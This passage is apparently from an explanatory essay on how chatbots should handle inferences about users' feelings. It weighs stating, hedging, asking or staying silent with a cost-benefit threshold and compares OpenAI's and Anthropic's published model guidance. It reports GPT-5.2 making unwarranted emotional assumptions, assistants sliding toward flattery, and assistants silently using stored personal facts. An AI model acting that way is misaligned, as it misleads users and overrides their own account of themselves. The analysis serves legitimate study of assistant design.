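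At work, people were more favourable towards improving safety or supporting the mental health of a whole group than towards diagnosing individuals. People in the minority sample were more concerned about privacy than those in the representative sample, but more positive about purposes that could improve support or access to care. Trust in the employer or health provider also influenced people's judgements.

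Corvite and colleagues analysed written answers from the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The survey also combined what people say or type with how they say it, so it can't show what participants think about inferences from text alone. Participants were imagining an employer or a health provider, so the survey doesn't show how they would feel about a chatbot they had chosen to confide in.

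## How a model should respond: state, hedge, ask or decline

Someone who chooses to confide in a chatbot is in a different position from an employee whose employer monitors them, but may still find the chatbot's remarks about their feelings wrong or unwelcome. A model that has inferred a feeling can say so, ask about it or keep quiet. The best choice depends on how likely the inference is to be right, and on the effects a correct remark and a mistaken one would each have.

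### Five replies to one message

Suppose someone has spent an hour working on a report with a chatbot. The chatbot's latest draft is poor, and the user types, "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight." The chatbot could:

- state the feeling: "You're angry about the draft."
- hedge it: "It sounds as if that draft was frustrating."
- ask: "Are you annoyed with the draft, or would you just rather write it yourself?"
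- answer the content without comment: "Sections 2 and 4 need the most work. Here are the figures to check first."
- decline to infer: "I can't tell from that how you feel."

The question commits the model to less than the first two replies do, but it isn't neutral, because it implies that the user might be annoyed. The model could instead ask what the report needs that the draft lacks. The answer would be useful whatever the user feels, and an annoyed user would have a chance to say so.

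A model that answers without comment may still be relying on an unspoken inference that the user is annoyed. Declining to infer emotions, by contrast, mostly suits direct requests, such as when a user asks "Do I sound angry?" or a developer wants an anger score for every message. In the conversation about the report, it would be odd for the model to say it won't judge the user's mood, since nobody had asked.

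### When a guess is worth saying

The rule for deciding what a suicide alarm justifies also works for remarks about feelings. If $p$ is now the probability that an attribution is right, $B$ the good that a correct one does and $C$ the harm that a wrong one does, the model should speak only when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose the benefit of naming a feeling correctly is $B = 1$ and the harm of naming it wrongly is $C = 3$. The model should then state the feeling only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 60%, stating it loses 0.6 on average ($0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$), and at 90% it gains 0.6.

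The three-to-one ratio is a judgement about this case. Telling angry users that they are angry does a little good at best, since they usually know. If a user was only tired, being told they are angry can irritate them and turn a conversation about a report into one about their mood. Someone who puts more weight on recognising users' feelings might set $B$ equal to $C$, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

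The rule compares a flat statement with silence and ignores the other replies, which have gains and losses of their own. These values are invented:

| Reply | Gain if angry | Loss if not | Average at 20% | Average at 50% | Average at 80% | Average at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 3 | −2.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Hedge | 0.8 | 1 | −0.64 | −0.10 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
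| No comment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, silence is best when the chance that the person is angry is below about 29%, asking is best from there to 73%, hedging from 73% to 91%, and a flat statement above 91%. At 80%, a flat statement passes the 75% test but hedging is still better, so passing the test doesn't make a flat statement the best choice.

The calculation also leaves out the harm silence can do if the user wanted someone to notice. If silence does harm $S$ whenever the user is angry, the threshold for a flat statement becomes $C/(B + C + S)$, which is 60% when $S = 1$. It also leaves out repetition, though the tenth remark about someone's mood in one evening is more annoying than the first. And when the person being described is absent, as when a user pastes in a manager's message, most of the harm from a mistake falls on that person, who can't correct it.

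The rule also assumes that a correct attribution does some good. If the user has said "Just fix the tables, please," even an accurate comment on their mood may be unwelcome. If it is, $B$ is negative and the remark isn't justified, however certain the model is.

### How sure a model can be

In the study of posts labelled by their own authors, about 38% of the emotions that models assigned were ones the author had chosen. If a chatbot's guesses were right that often, the invented values above would favour asking and rule out both hedging and stating. Accuracy varied widely, though, and readers did well when the words were explicit. If the user had written "I'm furious about this draft," the model could confidently state that the user was furious, because it would only be repeating the user's own account.

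To apply the rule to a particular message, a model has to identify which kind of case it is, so calibration matters as much as accuracy. Suppose a model puts the chance of anger at 80% when such guesses are right only half the time. It would hedge, for an expected average gain of 0.44, but would actually lose 0.10 on average. A better-calibrated model with no more insight into the user would ask a question instead and gain 0.15.

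A chatbot's confidence in its reading of people may be misplaced. In the study of ambiguous situations in relationships and at work, different models gave contradictory interpretations with equal confidence. The training that turns a language model into a chatbot may also make calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions before that training and noticeably less so afterwards. Calibration is harder to check on emotions than on exam questions, which have agreed answers. It would mean collecting many of a model's judgements at each level of confidence and asking the writers how they had felt.

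A developer who used observer labels for this check could get a misleading result. Suppose a model correctly estimates an 80% chance that observers will call a message angry. Suppose also that writers are angry in 60% of the messages that observers call angry and in 10% of the others, and that the model's estimate carries no further information about the writer. The chance that this writer is angry is then $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 50%. A model that treated 80% as the chance that the writer is angry would hedge when it should ask.

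A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one group. In the invented company where a model handled one dialect worse than another, 64% of its anger flags were right in group A and 23% in group B. By the values in the table, the same flag would justify asking someone in group A but saying nothing to someone in group B. A model that had learned only the overall figure would ask both.

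### What people gain from acknowledgement

The sizes of $B$ and $C$ are partly an empirical question. In 2021 Alisa Yu, Justin Berg and Julian Zlatev published six studies of "emotional acknowledgement", or putting another person's emotion into words ("You seem upset"). People put more trust in someone who acknowledged an emotion than in someone who noticed it and said nothing. The effect was stronger for negative emotions than for positive ones.

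They also found that someone who mistook a positive emotion for a negative one still earned more trust than someone who stayed silent, but someone who mistook a negative emotion for a positive one did not. If that carried over to chatbots, $C = 3$ would be too pessimistic when a model tells a contented user that they seem upset.

Acknowledging someone's emotions may not earn a chatbot the trust it earns a colleague. Researchers attribute that trust to the time and effort the colleague appears willing to give, since saying "You seem upset" risks spending the next half hour hearing why. A chatbot gives up no time by listening. It can also open every answer with such a remark, whereas a colleague tends to make one only occasionally.

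An experiment published in 2024 by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak fits this explanation. Replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by other people did, but people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI. Chatbot users know from the start that an AI is replying, so a well-worded acknowledgement may still help them, but probably less than if a person had written the same words. A fluent reply could also make users feel heard even if it misinterprets what they meant.

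In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing something, William Miller and Stephen Rollnick teach "reflections", which are guesses about what the client means or feels. Counsellors word these guesses as statements, because a question can put the client on the defensive. They also tend to understate the emotion slightly. A client who hears "That annoyed you a little" will often say it was worse than that, while one who hears "You were furious" may deny the feeling.

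A chatbot could use the same understatement. "That draft wasn't much help" leaves an angry user room to say more and gives a calm one nothing to object to. It lowers $C$ considerably and $B$ only slightly. The preference for statements is harder to transfer, because a counsellor can watch the client's face and withdraw a bad guess within seconds, and the client came to talk about feelings. That preference still suggests that the table understates the burden of asking, at least for someone who has already answered several of the chatbot's questions.

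Adding "it sounds as if" to a guess isn't enough by itself. The study of ambiguous situations found that a model can hedge and still lead the user to a single conclusion. A hedge helps when the user can easily reject the guess and the rest of the reply would still make sense without it.

### "You're not broken"

In March 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant could feel "cringe" and overbearing, or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It wrote this when announcing GPT-5.3 Instant, the newer model in the archery example.

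Its example is a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 began by assuring the user that they weren't broken and that it wasn't just them. It then listed reasons why dating in the city is hard, such as long working hours and people who expect to move away soon. Towards the end it offered possible explanations that involved the user, and added that none of them made the user unlovable.

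The reassurance "You're not broken" only makes sense as a reply to someone who fears they are, though that opening never directly says the user feels this way. The user may have been lonely and had that fear, but they may equally have been grumbling after a dull date or curious about the city. If they hadn't thought of themselves as broken, the reassurance introduces the idea. Reassurance can therefore be a riskier form of attribution than an open guess. A user can easily correct "You sound discouraged," but to reject "You're not broken" they have to explain that they never thought they were.

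GPT-5.3 dropped the line and opened by saying that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, usually not because something is wrong with them. This offers much the same comfort, but because it is about people in general, it can be true whatever this user feels, and a user who doesn't need it can ignore it. OpenAI also cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath.", which suit only an agitated reader.

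The new reply still makes an attribution. Further down, GPT-5.3 tells the user that, judging by how they talk about relationships, they tend to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth. The question in the example is eight words long and mentions none of these. The model may have drawn on earlier conversations, since it also mentions that the user will soon be moving to New York. But nearly everyone would agree that they tend to want those four things. Such a remark is very likely to be right but gives the user almost no new information, so $B$ is close to zero even though $p$ is close to one.

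Both versions ended by asking the user for details. GPT-5.2 asked for their age range, what they were looking for and what kept going wrong. GPT-5.3 asked whether they weren't meeting people they liked, or whether things started well and then failed to deepen. The user's answers to either set of questions would have supplied the evidence missing from the reassurance and the character sketch. If the model had only given the facts about the city and asked one of these questions, it would hardly have needed to guess.

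ChatGPT's users can also adjust how warm and enthusiastic its replies are. The setting gives the model some direct evidence of what a user wants, but only in general. Someone who likes a warm tone for advice about dating might find it grating in an answer about a spreadsheet.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version deals mainly with what users want done (OpenAI, 2025). It lists misunderstanding the task among the main risks, with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This reasoning resembles the threshold rule, because when the model is about to delete files, $C$ is enormous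 and asking a question takes almost no effort.

The 2025 version also allows models to act on what users imply. Contextual cues, background knowledge or a user's history can override its weakest rules, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at this level, partly to avoid paternalism. A run of curt messages could presumably also lead the model to drop pleasantries, and the user would lose nothing else if the model misread the messages.

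OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it did so because models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Spec has a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what someone intends and prefers.

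*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary comparing the old and new versions, summarises this guidance. The model should use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. Where possible, it should work the context in silently or naturally. Silence is plainly best for a preference such as metric units, because it spares the user a running commentary on themselves. But when the model silently acts on an inference about someone's emotional state, any mistake goes uncorrected.

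In a passage of the revision that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also discusses how a model should judge what someone wants. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations the user didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

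In the case of the report, the model could point out that two of the sections are sound and that redoing only the others would save half the night. Its expectation that the user would regret the whole plan by midnight would not justify withholding the file.

When there is a draft to discuss, a model can often avoid the harder claim about the writer by talking about the text. In the email example, the model has to judge that the email is angry to suggest a pause, but it doesn't have to judge whether the user is. "This reads as angry" is a claim about perceived emotion, which models predict fairly well, and the user may want to know it even if they feel calm.

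Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases. That complaint could apply to the email example, since few people would mind being told once that they might regret sending it. A harder case would be a user who says they have calmed down and wants the email sent now, but is still typing in capitals. The passage suggests that the model should send it, perhaps after one remark.

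Under the revised guidance, models should approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from its sense of what they would like to hear. The rule makes sense even though the model might well guess correctly, because a correct guess would lead it to flatter the user.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

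*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

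They also distinguish what someone immediately asks for from the goal behind it, much as a communicative intention differs from a further purpose. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work. Claude should therefore point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. If the guess about the goal is wrong, mentioning a bug does less harm than rewriting someone's code.

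Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who says that their boss will fire them if they can't fix their code. They write that Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it". They treat noticing the stress and mentioning it as separate steps, and the second is optional. In many such conversations, the best response to the stress is probably to fix the code quickly. They want Claude to give weight to users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or dishonest.

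Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, and one of their reasons concerns emotional conversations. A model trained always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. GPT-5.2's habit of reassuring people who hadn't asked for it looks like a similar reflex, though OpenAI hasn't said what caused it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgement makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

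Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI, which relies on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic, which relies on character. He regrets that OpenAI removed passages telling its models to love humanity and be curious, which it had classed as guidance on style. For the message about the report, the two documents lead to much the same replies. Under both, the model could adapt to the user's frustration but should not take a decision out of the user's hands. The examples of the angry email and the worried programmer don't indicate how sure the model should be before it speaks.

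### How often assistants read their users' minds

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how closely they follow it, using 596 prompts. Another OpenAI model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. The results don't include GPT-5.2 Instant, so they can't show whether the change of tone in March made a difference.

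The test is also too coarse for questions about emotions. Its prompts cover 225 points of the Spec, with fewer than three for each, so a model could reassure every user that they weren't broken and lose very few marks. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,840 conversations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. The assistants were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6-luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. In 74.7% of the assistants' messages, a trained classifier found signs that the assistant was treating the user as having a mental state, such as feeling, wanting or understanding something.

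The definition is broad enough to include "It sounds like you have a great plan already", as well as hedged and negated statements, but it excludes suggestions about what the user could do. Two trained people who applied it to a small sample agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93). Kappa was 0.75 to 0.80 between the classifier's labels and those of the AI judge that had trained it.

The figure also averages over assistants with three kinds of instructions. Compared with neutral instructions, those to put the user's comfort and approval first raised the rate by 11.1 points, and those to promote the user's independence raised it by 6.1 points. If the three kinds were about equally common, assistants with neutral instructions attributed a mental state to the user in roughly 69% of their messages. Since instructions to promote independence also raised the rate, a high rate isn't in itself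 a sign of flattery.

None of these percentages is an error rate, because Yan and colleagues didn't separate guesses from repetitions of what the user had said, or check whether the guesses were right. In a sample of the conversations, 96% of the simulated users' messages already stated something about what the user thought, felt or wanted. Many of the assistants' attributions may therefore have been repetitions, which are the safest kind.

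The rate rose when there was more feeling to respond to. It was 17.2 points higher when the simulated user wanted personal guidance than when they wanted help with an everyday task, and 7.7 points higher for users whose instructions described them as prone to worry than for users without such a description. This pattern could come from a sensible assistant or from one that assumed distress whenever a conversation turned personal.

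The models differed greatly in how they responded to a developer's instructions. An instruction to put the user's comfort first raised the rate by 29.7 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 3.0 to 4.5 points for each of the other three. A developer who asks for a more comforting assistant could therefore get a slight change of tone from one model and frequent remarks about the user's state of mind from another.

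The study also suggests a problem with using context "naturally". Yan and colleagues gave half the assistants five facts about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions, without telling the simulated users. This hardly changed how often the assistants attributed mental states to the users. But for two of the four models playing users, 9.4% and 7.7% of messages included a question about where the assistant got its information. Without the stored facts, the share was at most 1.4% for every model. A model may mention a detail about someone's job as if it were natural context when the person has no idea where it came from.

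Simulated users have no feelings for an assistant to get right or wrong. Yan and colleagues also took their scenarios from a collection designed to test whether assistants encourage intimacy and dependence, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

### Declining to infer

Hedging does not justify a guess that has no evidence behind it. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which can talk with people by voice, uses the term "ungrounded inference" for conclusions about a speaker that the audio alone can't support, such as their religion, intelligence, personality or criminal history. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for these inferences, but to give hedged answers about a speaker's accent, because a recording does contain evidence of it. In OpenAI's tests, the share of requests that the model handled correctly rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one.

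The tests measured whether GPT-4o refused or hedged when it should, not whether its guesses were accurate, but the distinction behind them is sound. If a person's voice contains no information about whether they are religious, a calibrated model can only give the rate of religion among speakers in general. Saying "you may be religious" would then present a fact about the population as an observation about the person.

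OpenAI's examples were of lasting traits. Passing emotions are easier to infer from a voice than religion, but harder than accent. A recording is good evidence of how someone sounds but, as the MuSE results showed, much weaker evidence of how they feel. A voice assistant could therefore answer "Do I sound nervous?" with a hedge, but should be much more reluctant to answer "Am I nervous?"

Voice products have since moved towards using more of the audio they receive. But gpt-realtime's false alarms about pain show why refusing to answer can be right. The model did no better than chance, so it had no basis for saying whether someone was in pain.

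Developers who want labels instead of conversation can build the same option into their systems. A model told to sort every message into anger, joy or sadness has to guess even when a message shows no emotion. If the developer allows "can't tell" as an answer, and scores a right label as 1, a wrong label as −3 and "can't tell" as 0, the model should choose a label only when it is more than 75% sure. For short messages such as the one about the report, most of the answers would then be "can't tell". A manager might find that disappointing, but it would summarize what the messages reveal more fairly than assigning an emotion to every one.
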